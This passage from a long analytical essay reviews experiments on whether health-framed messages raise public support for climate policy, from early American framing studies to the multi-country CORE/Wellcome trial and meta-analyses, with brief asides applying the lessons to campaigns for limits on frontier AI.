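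The 60% who trust their own doctor may not extend the same trust to a joint editorial by doctors who campaign. Their own doctor knows their medical history and has no obvious reason to mislead them, while the editor of *The Lancet* and the head of a global health alliance are strangers.

People's trust in doctors doesn't prove that doctors influence them, either. To measure influence, researchers have to vary what people hear about doctors' views, or who delivers the message, and see what changes. In one of the best experiments of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2022, Bartoš and colleagues found that Czechs badly underestimated how many doctors trusted the covid vaccines. They told a random half of their participants the true figure, about 90%. Vaccination in that group rose by around four percentage points, and the difference lasted for months.

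That is good evidence that a medical consensus can change what people do, but it may not carry over to climate policy. Doctors are obvious experts on vaccines, and anyone they persuaded could book an appointment. Fewer people would consider doctors experts on power stations, and those who are persuaded have no equivalent step to take.

Most health professionals who answer surveys about climate change say they want to speak up about it. Kotcher and colleagues surveyed 4,654 of them in 12 countries for a 2021 article in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. Most felt responsible for educating the public and policymakers. The obstacle they reported most often was a lack of time, and they said that training, patient leaflets and policy statements from their professional bodies would help. The respondents were members of health organisations who chose to take part, so the typical doctor is probably less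 keen to speak up.

### The risk to trust

Doctors who campaign may lose the trust of conservative patients, who may then also ignore their advice on vaccines or blood pressure. An experiment by Floyd Zhang, published in 2023, gives reason to take this worry seriously. Zhang showed some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on covid vaccines. The endorsement did little to change anyone's view of the candidates.

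But endorsing a candidate is different from supporting a policy. In an earlier American experiment, published in 2017, Kotcher and colleagues varied what a fictional climate scientist said, from reporting a finding to calling for a particular measure. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. The result is reassuring, though he was a scientist rather than a doctor, and the experiment came before the pandemic made medical advice so partisan.

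The risk probably depends on how far doctors stray from subjects that patients consider them expert in. A lung specialist who wants a coal plant closed takes little risk. Atwoli and colleagues also attacked "damaging austerity policies" and called for debt relief. Whatever the merits of those views, they give new reasons to stop reading to a conservative who might have accepted the medical argument.

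### The risk of staying in the hospital

The other main objection is that governments can accept the health argument and spend a little on clinics while continuing to burn coal. The record of the summits mostly supports this. Health ministers attend the Health Days and can improve hospitals and heat warnings, but they rarely make decisions about oil fields.

Supporters of adaptation can reasonably reply that hospitals need protection from floods now, whether or not governments agree on oil. Alexandre Padilha, Brazil's health minister, told the Belém launch that the climate had already changed, so governments had no alternative but to adapt. According to IISD, a think tank that follows the negotiations, the head of the Pan American Health Organization said there that 67% of health facilities in the Americas were exposed to climate hazards.

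This is a good argument for paying for adaptation, but it doesn't answer the worry that governments will do nothing else. Nina Renshaw of the Clean Air Fund, a charity, pointed out at the time that health ministries couldn't keep bailing out hospitals if emissions continued. Governments also seem to be losing interest in the subject. According to the Countdown, the share that mentioned health and climate change in their yearly UN speeches fell from 62% in 2021 to 30% in 2024.

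An earlier campaign by doctors didn't have this problem, because they insisted that medicine had nothing to offer. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, and Yevgeny Chazov, a Soviet one, helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980. Its members warned that a nuclear bomb dropped on a city would destroy hospitals, kill many of the doctors, and leave far more people with burns than the surviving doctors could treat. They concluded that prevention was the only remedy. Some American hospitals refused to reserve beds for the casualties of a future war, arguing that such plans made nuclear war look survivable. The group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and two years later the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. It's hard to know how much the doctors contributed, since Mikhail Gorbachev and a mass peace movement were also pressing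 for disarmament. Their campaign shows that doctors can win a large audience for warnings about a future catastrophe. But they could draw on the records of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and campaigners against catastrophic AI risk have nothing comparable.

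## The first American experiments: health against environment and national security

Doctors were campaigning on climate change before anyone had tested whether the health argument worked on the public. Maibach and colleagues knew of no evidence on the question when they began their study in 2009. Over the next few years, American researchers compared the health frame with other frames, tested it against an opponent's arguments, and checked whether it led people to act.

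### Seventy readers with highlighter pens

Maibach and colleagues interviewed 70 adults, with 10 to 13 from each of the Six Americas. They recruited most of the participants on the National Mall in Washington or at an outlet mall in Maryland. After a long conversation about global warming, each person read a one-page essay by the researchers. Of its 18 sentences, five introduced the subject, seven described the health threats, four described the health benefits of climate measures, and two concluded. Readers marked anything especially clear or helpful in green and anything confusing or unhelpful in pink.

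A sentence scored 1 if the reader marked it only in green, −1 if only in pink, and 0 otherwise, so a reader's total could run from −18 to 18. The average total was 9.27 among the Alarmed and −4.64 among the Dismissive. The researchers also rated each person's general comments as positive, mixed or negative.

The researchers expected every group except the Dismissive to react positively. The Alarmed and the Concerned clearly did on both measures. The Cautious liked the individual sentences, but their general comments were not reliably positive. The Disengaged responded similarly, but their sentence scores fell just short of statistical significance. The Doubtful showed no reliable positive reaction on either measure, although in 39% of their comments they expressed agreement, called the essay informative or said it offered useful advice.

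The clearest positive response came from people who were already worried. But there were only 12 Doubtful readers, too few to rule out a modest effect on them. The questionnaire also sorted people into the right group only about 80% of the time, so two or three of the 12 probably belonged in other groups.

Every group except the Alarmed rated the sentences about health benefits above those about health threats. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average gap was about 3 points, and it was largest among the Dismissive, at 6. All six groups liked the sentences about cleaner energy, healthier air, and towns where people can walk and cycle, but they liked a sentence that recommended eating less meat less than these.

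Maibach and colleagues suggested that health advocates might do better to talk about solutions than to keep describing the problem. But they acknowledged that everyone had read about the threats first, so readers may simply have warmed to the essay as they went along. The two closing sentences scored about 3 points higher than the opening ones, almost the same gap as between the benefits and the threats. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to give half the readers the benefits first.

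They also had no environmental essay for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the health framing worked better than the usual environmental one. And a Dismissive reader who highlights a sentence about cycle paths in green may like cycle paths without being any more concerned about climate change.

### Three versions of one article

In December 2010, Nisbet, Maibach and two colleagues ran a randomised experiment that did include a comparison. They gave each person in a nationally representative online sample of 1,127 Americans one of three news articles about climate change. The articles were about 610 words long and had the same structure, but one focused on the environment, one on national security and one on health. Each described both the risks of climate change and the benefits of acting on it. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful and the ones that made them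 angry, and the researchers counted them.

The health article produced the most hope, followed by the environment article and then the security article. But the overall effect of the frame on hope was only marginally significant, so these differences could realistically be due to chance.

The Cautious, the Disengaged and the Dismissive, who were among the people the health article was meant to reach, all found more hope in it than in either of the others. The Concerned found most hope in the environment article, and the Alarmed found plenty in all three, with slightly more in the security article. Switching everyone to the health message might therefore slightly reduce enthusiasm among existing supporters.

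These group results need caution because few people in each group read each article. Only 115 people were Disengaged, for example, or about 40 for each article. Differences between groups can also be misleading. In *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* (2024), Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues re-analysed ten studies that had reported different effects on different political parties, and found that the differences often weren't robust. A message may seem to work differently on Republicans when the real reason is something that tends to go with being Republican, such as age or religion. They didn't test the Six Americas, but the same problem could arise there.

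The differences in anger were clearer, with security producing the most and health the least. The two sentences that most often angered the Doubtful and the Dismissive were about security. One reported that a Pentagon review had called global warming a "key issue" likely to harm national security, and the other described limiting warming as a "win-win".

This was surprising because many people had assumed conservatives would respond well to the Pentagon's view. The researchers suggested that these readers may have resented seeing a cause they cared about used to sell one they rejected. Or they may not have believed the claim. Either way, appealing to an audience's values can annoy them more than the ordinary message does.

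Anger is an ambiguous measure, though. The Alarmed were also angriest at the security article, and people who accept climate change may be angry about the damage or the lack of action, which could make them more likely to act. The researchers acknowledged that anger could have opposite effects on different groups.

Hope is ambiguous too. The researchers chose it partly because hopeful people tend to support climate policies, but that correlation doesn't show that a hopeful article creates support. In the health article, 57% of readers clicked on a sentence about redesigning towns for walking, cycling and public transport. The benefits it listed were fewer cars, lower emissions, fewer traffic deaths, weight loss, stronger bones and possibly a sharper mind in old age. Such a list would appeal even to someone who thinks climate change is a hoax.

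Other researchers measured policy support directly. Nisbet, in *Sciences, Publics, Politics* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), describes an experiment by Cornell researchers on passengers of a Seattle-area ferry. Right-leaning passengers were significantly more likely to support regulating the fossil fuel industry when they read about ocean damage as a risk to human health rather than to ecosystems. Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues (2018), in *How Americans respond to information about global warming's health impacts*, used a national sample and found that information about health impacts could increase engagement with the issue and reduce political polarisation. Some health effects, such as illness from contaminated food and water, struck people as newer and more worrying than others.

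### What happens when someone answers back

By 2019, Nisbet had gone from promoting reframing to doubting it. One reason was that the political scientist James Druckman had pointed out that most framing experiments show people a message without opposing arguments. Outside the laboratory, people also hear opponents say the science is uncertain or climate policy costs too much. Nisbet concluded that his health studies had probably overestimated the effect of the frame.

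McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, tried to fix this problem. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of ten invented news articles. The basic version briefly mentioned a new climate report and calls to cut emissions. Other versions added about 300 words arguing that cuts would help the economy, strengthen national security, improve public health or fulfil the Christian duty to care for God's creation. Half of the articles ended with 142 words summarising the usual claims of people who deny climate change.

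The researchers first asked whether policies to cut emissions would help with the issue the article had discussed. The table shows how far each frame moved answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the basic article without the denial text.

| Frame | Shown alone | Shown with the denial text |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (not significant) |
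| Christian stewardship | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.47 |

McCright and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the denial text cancelled the health message, so their conclusion that the health frame held no promise is too strong. They drew it because the frame's effect was no longer significant once the denial text appeared. But a result can go from just significant to just not significant without any real change, and their own test found no significant difference between the health results with and without the denial text (p = 0.35).

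It does show that the health message had a small effect to begin with. Perhaps most readers already thought that cutting emissions would be good for health, which would leave less room for persuasion than on the economy or security. (The odd result for Christian stewardship came entirely from non-religious readers and may be a fluke.)

The security frame did much better here than in the earlier experiment, but the two results are compatible, because a message can persuade most readers that climate policy helps national security and still anger the rest. McCright and colleagues measured average beliefs in a sample that was more liberal and less religious than the country as a whole, while the backlash in the earlier experiment came mainly from the Doubtful and the Dismissive.

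The researchers also tested the frames' effects on more general views, such as whether climate change is real, what it will do, and whether the country should cut emissions aggressively. The health frame had no significant positive effect on any of these views. Only the economic frame did, by raising support for cutting emissions.

The denial text lowered all of these measures, mainly among conservatives. The researchers estimated that it reduced support for emissions cuts by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale among the most conservative readers and had practically no effect on the most liberal.

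A frame might work alone but fail against an opponent for a few reasons. The simplest is that the opponent can attack an assumption the message depends on. An opponent who denies that the planet is warming also rejects every claim that warming harms health. That denial doesn't rebut a co-benefit such as cleaner air, which the opponent would have to answer differently, perhaps by saying that higher electricity prices will stop poor people from running their air conditioners.

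A denial message may also remind conservatives which side they are on. They have heard these arguments many times, so a few sentences may be enough to bring the rest to mind. McCright and colleagues offer a similar explanation. However, their denial text always came last, so some of its effect may have come from being what people read most recently.

Any test of messages about AI will have the same problem. If researchers show people a paragraph about chatbots harming children without an industry reply that parental controls will fix it, they will probably overestimate how much support for limits on frontier AI the paragraph would win in a real campaign.

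### More worried, but less willing to sign

Campaigns need people to act as well as to agree. Levine and Kline tested agreement and action separately in *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?* and found that one can rise while the other falls.

In May 2016 the researchers worked with a national environmental organisation to email 100,708 women over 30, using addresses from Care2, a large petition website. Every email asked the reader to sign a petition for clean energy, and signing would also make her a member of the organisation. A third of the women got only this basic appeal. Another third got an extra passage about the risks that action would reduce, and the final third got a passage on how clean energy would improve health by reducing air and water pollution.

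The basic email brought in 321 signatures, the version that added risks 269, and the version that added health benefits 366. About 1% of recipients signed each version, which is normal for cold emails. Adding the risks cut signatures by 16% (p = 0.03), although the partner organisation had predicted an increase. The gain from adding the benefits was less certain (p = 0.08), but the difference between the benefits and risks versions was very unlikely to be due to chance.

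Levine and Kline's explanation is that political action takes time and energy, and illness uses up both. A woman who has a chronic condition or is looking after a sick parent may agree that climate change threatens health and worry more about it. But the message also reminds her how little time and energy she has to spare, so she closes the email.

To test this, they ran a survey experiment with similar messages on 526 people in November 2016. They asked whether each person, or a family member living with them, had had a health emergency in the past year, and 41% said yes. They also measured concern about climate change and invited people to join the mailing list of 350.org, a climate campaign group. The table shows the share who agreed to join.

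| | Basic message | Health risks added | Health benefits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent health emergency | 34.9% | 18.2% | 36.8% |
| No recent health emergency | 18.8% | 25.2% | 32.3% |

Among people with a recent emergency, the message about risks nearly halved the number who joined. It also raised their concern by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this was only marginally significant. Among everyone else, there was no sign that it discouraged people from joining. Levine and Kline checked whether the risks message had made people with a recent emergency more anxious or less hopeful than the basic message did, and found no difference.

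The pattern fits their explanation, but the evidence is weak. Each message reached only about 70 people with a recent emergency, so the fall from 34.9% to 18.2% amounts to about a dozen people. After the basic message, people with a recent emergency were also almost twice as likely to join as people without one, and Levine and Kline don't have an explanation for that. If that group happened to include unusually many people who were already keen to join, part of the fall was due to chance rather than the change in message.

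The email experiment is much larger, but it didn't measure concern or record who had been ill. Its passage about risks listed rising seas, droughts, floods, and shortages of food and water before mentioning "health issues that come with high temperatures", so it was not really a health message. The experiment shows that adding a list of climate dangers reduced the number of signatures, but it is weaker evidence of what an email about asthma alone would have done.

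Still, the same two researchers again found more concern and less action in related experiments published in 2017, which used messages that focused more directly on the reader's own well-being. *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*, their 2019 paper on the health work, presented the result as a finding about losses and gains in general.

Other researchers have also found that threats are a poor way to get people to act. In *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson report four field experiments, three of which used phone calls asking people to contact elected officials. They found scant evidence that negative messages about a policy produced more action than positive ones. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test of 17 messages, including one that called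 climate change a global health threat, on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message told people that collective action works and feels good, and it raised climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

Campaigners may still have reason to mention the risks. Kotcher, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Advocacy messages about climate and health are more effective*, found that messages worked better when they combined health risks with solutions and an appeal to social norms. Levine and Kline's risks email also offered a solution, so the details of wording probably matter a good deal.

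### How the findings grew in the retelling

Later accounts of these experiments often claim more than the researchers found, and sometimes the researchers themselves are responsible. In the results section of the 2010 study, Maibach and colleagues wrote that there was "no evidence" of a positive response among the Doubtful, but in the abstract they wrote "limited evidence". Two years later, the report of the three-article experiment cited the same study as showing that even groups sceptical of climate science found the health information compelling and useful. That claim has some basis, since the Doubtful and the Dismissive did like several sentences about cleaner air and better towns. But the Dismissive reacted badly to the essay as a whole, and about a third of their comments called it biased or alarmist.

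The three-article experiment went through a similar change. Sightline Institute, a think tank, said it compared how well three frames stirred people "to support climate solutions", and concluded that talking about health could help campaigners make progress with many new audiences. The experiment's main outcome was the number of sentences that made people hopeful or angry, which is very different from support for a carbon tax.

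Published experiments may also overstate how often framing works. Fesenfeld and colleagues found that 92% of 121 framing experiments on climate and the environment reported a significant main effect. When they surveyed the researchers, 50 of the 63 who replied said they had also found effects that weren't significant. Only 24 of those 50 had managed to publish such results, usually alongside significant ones.

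The early experiments support a modest case for the health frame. It seems to annoy sceptics less than the alternatives, and the promise of cleaner air and healthier towns appeals to people across the Six Americas. That may be enough to get the Cautious and the Disengaged to listen. There is much less evidence that the frame makes the Doubtful or the Dismissive more concerned about climate change, and they most liked the parts of the essay about benefits they could want without believing in climate change.

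The negative findings can also be overstated. McCright and colleagues didn't show that denial defeats the health frame. Levine and Kline, whose most successful email was about health, didn't show that talking about health puts people off.

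## Trials in many countries and the size of the effect

The early experiments all took place in the United States, where the political parties are unusually divided over climate change. Since 2020, researchers have tested health messages on tens of thousands of people in other countries, and campaigners have presented the results as a clear success. But researchers who pooled dozens of American experiments found that climate messages typically change opinion by only a few percentage points.

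### Choosing between two messages

In October 2020 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States for a team of academics, with funding from the Hertie School in Berlin. Each person saw five pairs of short statements about climate change and had to pick the statement in each pair that made them more likely to support policies to tackle it.

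A computer assembled each statement at random from four parts. A statement could present climate change as a threat or tackling it as an opportunity. Its theme could be health, the environment, the economy or migration. Its focus could be the world, the country, the community or "you personally", and its time frame could be now, 2030 or 2050, which makes 96 possible statements. Social scientists call this a conjoint experiment, and they like it because it can separate the effects of several parts of a message at once.

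Suppose a woman in Leeds sees one statement about a threat to health that is making the world worse now, and another about an economic opportunity that will make her own life better by 2050. She picks the first. Her choice doesn't show whether she was drawn to health, the threat, the world or the present day. But over tens of thousands of choices, health appears about equally often with every other part, so the other parts average out. If people pick health statements 53% of the time, the extra three points must be due to health. (A part that makes no difference scores 50%, because every pair has one winner and one loser.)

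The same feature makes the results easy to misread. Suppose 100 people choose between a health statement and a migration statement, and 55 choose health. All 100 may have supported climate policy already, or 40 may oppose every climate policy and have picked the statement they disliked less. The result is 55 to 45 in both cases, and the number of supporters may not have changed.

The researchers acknowledged this and repeated the analysis without anyone who was unwilling to pay anything for climate policy. The results were very similar, so opponents' choices probably weren't driving them. But that doesn't show how many opponents a message would win over. The scores are also relative, because they have to average 50%. One very unpopular theme therefore raises the scores of the others, and migration did badly in all five countries.

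A campaign for limits on frontier AI could easily make the same mistake. Voters might much prefer a statement about chatbots and children to one about extinction, even if reading it made them no more likely to support requiring approval before release. To find out whether a message wins support, the campaign would have to show it to some people and show others no message, then ask everyone whether they support the limit.

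### Who preferred health

People in China, India, the United Kingdom and the United States chose health statements more often than chance. In Germany the result was not statistically significant. People in all five countries chose environmental statements more often than chance, which counts against the view that the environmental frame has failed and needs replacing. Economic statements had no clear effect in any country.

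Statements about the present did better than chance in four of the five countries, and talking about 2050 put people off in those same four. In China, the exception, timing made no difference. This supports the basic idea of presenting climate change as a problem people already have.

The results fit poorly with the common explanation that health messages work because health is personal. Neha Dewan of the Wellcome Trust, quoted in Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action*, calls health "personal, proximal, relevant". But in Germany, India and the United Kingdom, statements about "you personally" did worse than chance, while statements about the whole world did better in those countries and in China. People seem to have preferred messages about health in general to messages about their own health. The researchers suggested that people might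 not have experienced the listed harms themselves but could easily believe that others had. The pattern also fits the view among political scientists that self-interest matters less for policy support than one might expect.

The researchers separately analysed people who were unconcerned about climate change, who made up 25% of the American sample and less than 17% of each of the others. Across the five countries, these people preferred statements about health and opportunities and disliked those about threats and migration. The preference for health came mainly from China and the United States. Unconcerned Americans also disliked environmental statements and preferred economic ones.

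The experiment's best evidence for the original argument for a health frame comes from the country where the most people were unconcerned. Those people preferred the health message to the environmental one. But there were only about 375 of them, they couldn't answer "neither", and preferring a message doesn't mean it would change their vote.

The October 2020 date is a further problem, because the covid-19 pandemic had made health the main subject of the news. British surveys conducted after the pandemic are less encouraging. *Informing public health messaging on health and climate change* (Graham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,009 UK adults in late 2023 what worried them most about climate change. Health and wellbeing ranked well below resources such as food and water, and below animals and nature. A second survey asked 1,006 adults what climate policies should focus on, and food, water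 and nature again ranked above health. Graham and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that focusing on health alone would raise support for climate policy.

Their surveys don't quite support that conclusion, because a message can persuade people even if its subject isn't their greatest worry. But the results suggest that the British preference for health in 2020 may have been partly due to the pandemic.

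### Twice as often, or twice as much?

The largest trial of health messages came five years later. The Climate Opinion Research Exchange (CORE), a research group based in Britain, ran it for Wellcome in September and October 2025, with 30,041 adults in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa. CORE published the results on 30 April 2026. ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* (2026) describes 16 messages, 12 about health and four about other subjects, and a control group that saw no message. This was a better test of persuasion than asking people to choose between statements, because the control group shows what people think without a message.

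Carbon News' *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026), a press release from the Global Climate and Health Alliance, reports that health information shifted attitudes "twice as often" as other information about climate risks. Journalists soon turned this into the much bigger claim that linking climate to health doubles public support, as in the headlines of Outlook Business' *Linking Climate to Health Doubles Public Support, Says Report* in India and the Mail & Guardian's *Study* (2026) in South Africa.

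Public support can't have doubled, because it had hardly any room to grow. In South Africa, 85% of respondents wanted the government to do more about climate change and 94% supported building more solar farms.

CORE's researchers asked many questions about concern, health harms, government action and 12 specific policies. "Twice as often" refers to the number of questions on which the group given a message answered significantly differently from the control group. Two articles on a jobs website for academics give the averages. According to *The Transformative Power of Climate-Health Messaging in South Africa*, a health message shifted 5.25 attitudes on average and a non-health message 2.63. In *Health-Focused Climate Messages Double Public Support in India*, Harlow gives averages of 10 for a health message and 5.25 for a non-health message.

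Both pairs of numbers give a ratio of about two, but they can't both be the average for the same set of questions. The South African article also attributes the Lancet Countdown's 546,000 yearly heat deaths to Africa, but that figure is for the whole world. Its details, and probably those of the Indian article, call for some caution.

Even with perfect numbers, a count of significant results would be a poor measure of how persuasive a message is. Each group in India had around 400 people, so when opinion is split about evenly, a difference has to reach roughly 7 percentage points to be significant. (The researchers used the full range of answers to each question, so they could probably detect slightly smaller changes.) Suppose a health message raises agreement with ten statements by 8 points each, and a message about nature raises it by 6. The count would be ten for the health message and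 zero for the nature message, although the nature message's effect was three quarters as large.

Some shifts will also be due to chance. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one comparison in twenty will be significant even if no message has any effect. This matters because the average non-health message shifted so few attitudes.

The effects in percentage points are more informative. In South Africa, the message about extreme heat raised the share of people who were "very concerned" by 10 points, and messages about children's health, mental health and food raised it by 7. In India, the messages about air pollution and access to healthcare raised the share of people demanding urgent action by 7 or 8 points. These are large effects for a short message, but they come from the most successful of the 16 messages. When researchers test many messages and report the most successful, luck usually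 explains part of why those messages did better.

Support for specific policies changed less. South Africans who saw no message backed an average of 9.45 of the 12 policies, and those who read about maternal health backed 9.74. That is one extra policy for every three or four people, or an average gain of 2.4 percentage points per policy. None of these figures measures the effect of the non-health messages, so they can't confirm that health messages had twice the effect.

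The advantage of health messages also varied between countries. In South Africa, they shifted 6.9 attitudes on average, compared with 3.75 for the other messages. In India the averages were closer, at 4 and 3.25, and a message about jobs and the economy did as well as the one about access to healthcare. The four non-health messages covered nature, future generations, jobs and the cost of living, so only one was the traditional environmental message that many news stories said had performed worse.

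The table gives the most effective message in each country and two of the survey's general results from Carbon News. The percentages are levels of opinion, not effects of the messages.

| Country | Want the government to do more on climate change | Want urgent action to prevent harm to health | Most effective message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 79% | 82% | Mental health |
| India | 66% | 74% | Air pollution |
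| Japan | 67% | 58% | Extreme heat |
| South Africa | 85% | 82% | Children's health |

Which policies people supported also matters to a campaigner who wants emissions cuts. The 12 policies included solar farms and public buildings where people can shelter from heatwaves. Respondents in India and Japan were especially keen on the buildings, according to Changemakr Asia. Support for solar power was also high, and the press release reports that awareness of health harms raised support for renewable energy and electric cars. Still, an increase in the average number of policies people support could come largely from measures that help them live with the heat.

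### What a small effect looks like

In 2016 the political scientists Bernauer and McGrath tested whether governments could win support for climate policy by changing the reason they gave for it. They tried arguments about technological innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, and better health. None of these raised support, and they concluded that simple reframing was unlikely to help. The test was demanding because it compared the new arguments with the usual one about the risks of climate change, so a health argument could fail it and still be more persuasive than no argument.

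Other researchers have used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different questions, researchers convert each result to a common scale. They take the difference between the message and control groups' average answers and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary.

To help picture such a number, the table shows where support for a measure would end up if everyone in a country read the message, assuming that exactly half the people supported it beforehand and that opinions follow a bell curve. The results come from *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication* (Li and Su, 2018) and *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021). The last column is a rough conversion that appears in neither paper.

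| Messages and outcome | Effect size | Support, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Su: all frames, all outcomes | 0.17 | 57% |
| Li and Su: all frames, policy support only | 0.33 | 63% |
| Li and Su: health frame, all outcomes | 0.04 | 51% |
| Rode and colleagues: messages meant to strengthen climate attitudes | 0.08 | 53% |
| Rode and colleagues: messages meant to create doubt | −0.29 | 39% |

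Only one of the comparisons in Li and Su was about health, although the paper looks like the strongest evidence against the health frame. They write in their abstract that health messages "barely influence" engagement with climate change, while environmental, economic and moral messages have small to medium effects. They report 10 studies and 26 comparisons in the abstract, but nine and 27 in the body of the paper.

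The health result came from a 2013 experiment on 647 citizen scientists, people who volunteer to help with research. They are probably more interested in nature than most people, so they are an odd group for testing a frame meant for the general public. The uncertainty range for the health effect also runs up to 0.19, which is higher than the average for all frames. Li and Su acknowledge in their discussion that they had only one health study. Their paper therefore provides very little evidence for or against health messages.

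Rode and colleagues had far more data, with 76 experiments and 76,033 participants, all in the United States. They didn't treat health as a separate category, so their average effect of 0.08 is for climate messages in general. They found no significant difference between types of message, or between liberals, moderates and conservatives. They would expect the effect in a new experiment to fall between −0.04 and 0.19. A health message in the United States could therefore do better than average and still have an effect most people would call small.

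They also found that messages changed belief in climate change more than support for policies. They suggest this is because policies cost money, and people can accept that the planet is warming without wanting to pay a tax. Li and Su found a larger effect on policy support than on concern, but they had only nine comparisons on policy, with a range from 0.04 to 0.61. The larger analysis is more reliable on this point.

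Worryingly for any campaign, messages meant to create doubt had more than three times the effect of messages on the other side. When people saw a climate message together with a sceptic's arguments, the average effect was 0.01, although the difference from unopposed messages fell just short of statistical significance. That fits the earlier finding that denial text lowered support for emissions cuts among conservatives.

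*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) later reached similar conclusions. It tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party.

A gain of 3 points could decide a close referendum. But these experiments measure the effect on people who have just read the message. If only a tenth of voters see it, and the gain among them is still 3 points, the gain across the electorate is 0.3 points.

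The Rockefeller Foundation gives a higher recent estimate, from a test in several countries. Support for climate measures rose by 10 percentage points among right-leaning people, from 61% to 71%, and by 4 points among left-leaning people. Messages about the consequences of climate change were about twice as effective as messages about jobs and innovation. This is much more hopeful for anyone trying to reach conservatives. However, the figures appear to describe the best messages, and support on the left probably had less room to rise.

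### What the 2023 review found

Wellcome had reason to expect good results from its trial. In 2023 it published a review in which George Mason University's climate communication centre examined nearly 200 studies in eight languages. The studies covered the public, health professionals and officials, and only some tested messages. According to Wellcome's *Highlighting health impacts of climate change and climate solutions sparks public support*, the reviewers found that health messages can raise support for climate action across the political spectrum, including among less concerned people. They found that messages about harms and benefits both worked, but those about benefits worked better. *The Impact of Public Health Messages on Audience Engagement* (2025), a later review, also calls the health approach encouraging, especially for people with little concern about climate change.

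The 2023 reviewers found too little data from outside the West, and the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication adds that many surveys had small samples or covered only particular cities. In its summary, the center says that research in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States "strongly suggests" that health framing can work. The paired-choice experiment covered the same five countries, so the claim probably relies heavily on a design that can't measure how many people a message persuades.

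The reviewers also reported a few studies in which health messages had no effect or backfired, including some where readers struggled to identify with the people being harmed. Messages about especially vulnerable groups were a particular risk because they may engage some readers while weakening concern among people outside those groups, and may increase polarisation.

This might happen because a healthy man of 35 who reads that heat kills the old and the sick learns that climate change is dangerous, but also that he is probably safe. If the victims are mainly poor people in another part of the country, he may also think of it as someone else's issue.

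CORE's results suggest that the problem depends on which group a message describes. Messages about children and mothers were among the most effective in South Africa, although both are vulnerable groups. Most people are related to children or know some, so they can care about the danger without facing it themselves. The warning probably applies more to groups that many readers consider distant or undeserving. For the same reason, stories in AI campaigns about chatbots harming children might spread more widely than stories about biased software harming a minority.

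### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare health messages with. CORE compared them with no message, which is the easiest test to pass. The five-country experiment compared them with other climate statements, including very unpopular ones about migration. Bernauer and McGrath tested whether health messages worked better than the standard argument for climate policy. A health message could pass the first two tests and fail the third without contradiction.

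The choice of outcome measure matters nearly as much. CORE's largest reported effects were on strong concern and demands for urgent action, and the effect on support for the listed policies was smaller. Another group of researchers found the same gap when they told people that climate change had made extreme weather more likely. The message raised belief in the connection by 4.5 to 6.1 points and increased worry, but had little effect on policy support. None of these results shows that people would act, and Levine and Kline's experiments suggest that a message can raise concern while reducing action.

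Researchers also disagree about what counts as health. The British surveys listed "health and wellbeing", food and water, and children as separate options. CORE classed messages about food and water insecurity and about children's health as health messages, and both were among its most effective. A British respondent who worried most about food and water would therefore not have been counted as choosing health in the surveys, but might have responded to what CORE called a health message.

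The effect also depends on the country, although nobody has fully explained how. Presenting climate policy as an opportunity helped in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and made no clear difference in India, but in Germany it did worse than presenting climate change as a threat. The researchers suggested that Germans are used to politicians and journalists describing climate change as a threat, so a cheerful message may sound like an attempt to play it down. An American finding about health messages may likewise not hold in other countries.

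It is less clear whether health messages work better on people who don't already connect climate change with health. Dustin Gilbreath, who led CORE's trial, suggests in Changemakr Asia that health is a newer argument for some audiences than jobs or the cost of living, which campaigners have used "over and over again". That would help explain why health did well. But at least three quarters of people in CORE's four countries already knew that climate change was harming health, and 93% of Brazilians were at least somewhat concerned about climate change.

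The novelty of the particular harm may matter more than the novelty of the general link between climate change and health. Brazilians responded most to the message about mental health, which surprised Dewan, and in the American experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, people found some of the less familiar illnesses more worrying. But air pollution is already well known in India, and it was the most effective message there.

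The year probably matters as well, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the trials. The Americans in Bernauer and McGrath's experiments had heard less about climate and health than people have today, and people in 2020 were living through a pandemic. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to repeat an experiment with the same messages in the same country several years later.

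### How long the effect lasts

Neither large trial measured whether the effect lasted. The five-country experiment recorded people's choices as they read, and CORE measured attitudes in the same survey that presented the messages. A South African who became "very concerned" after reading about heat may or may not have felt the same a month later.

Evidence from other climate messages suggests that forgetting is a problem. In an American study published in 2022, Nyhan, Porter and Wood gave people science articles about climate change and questioned them in later surveys. The articles made people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement soon faded, and reading a sceptical opinion piece could wipe it out.

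The effect of a single health message may fade in the same way. Real campaigns repeat their messages, which could make the effect last longer or make people tired of them. To find out, researchers would have to send health messages to the same people for months and question them again well after the messages stop.

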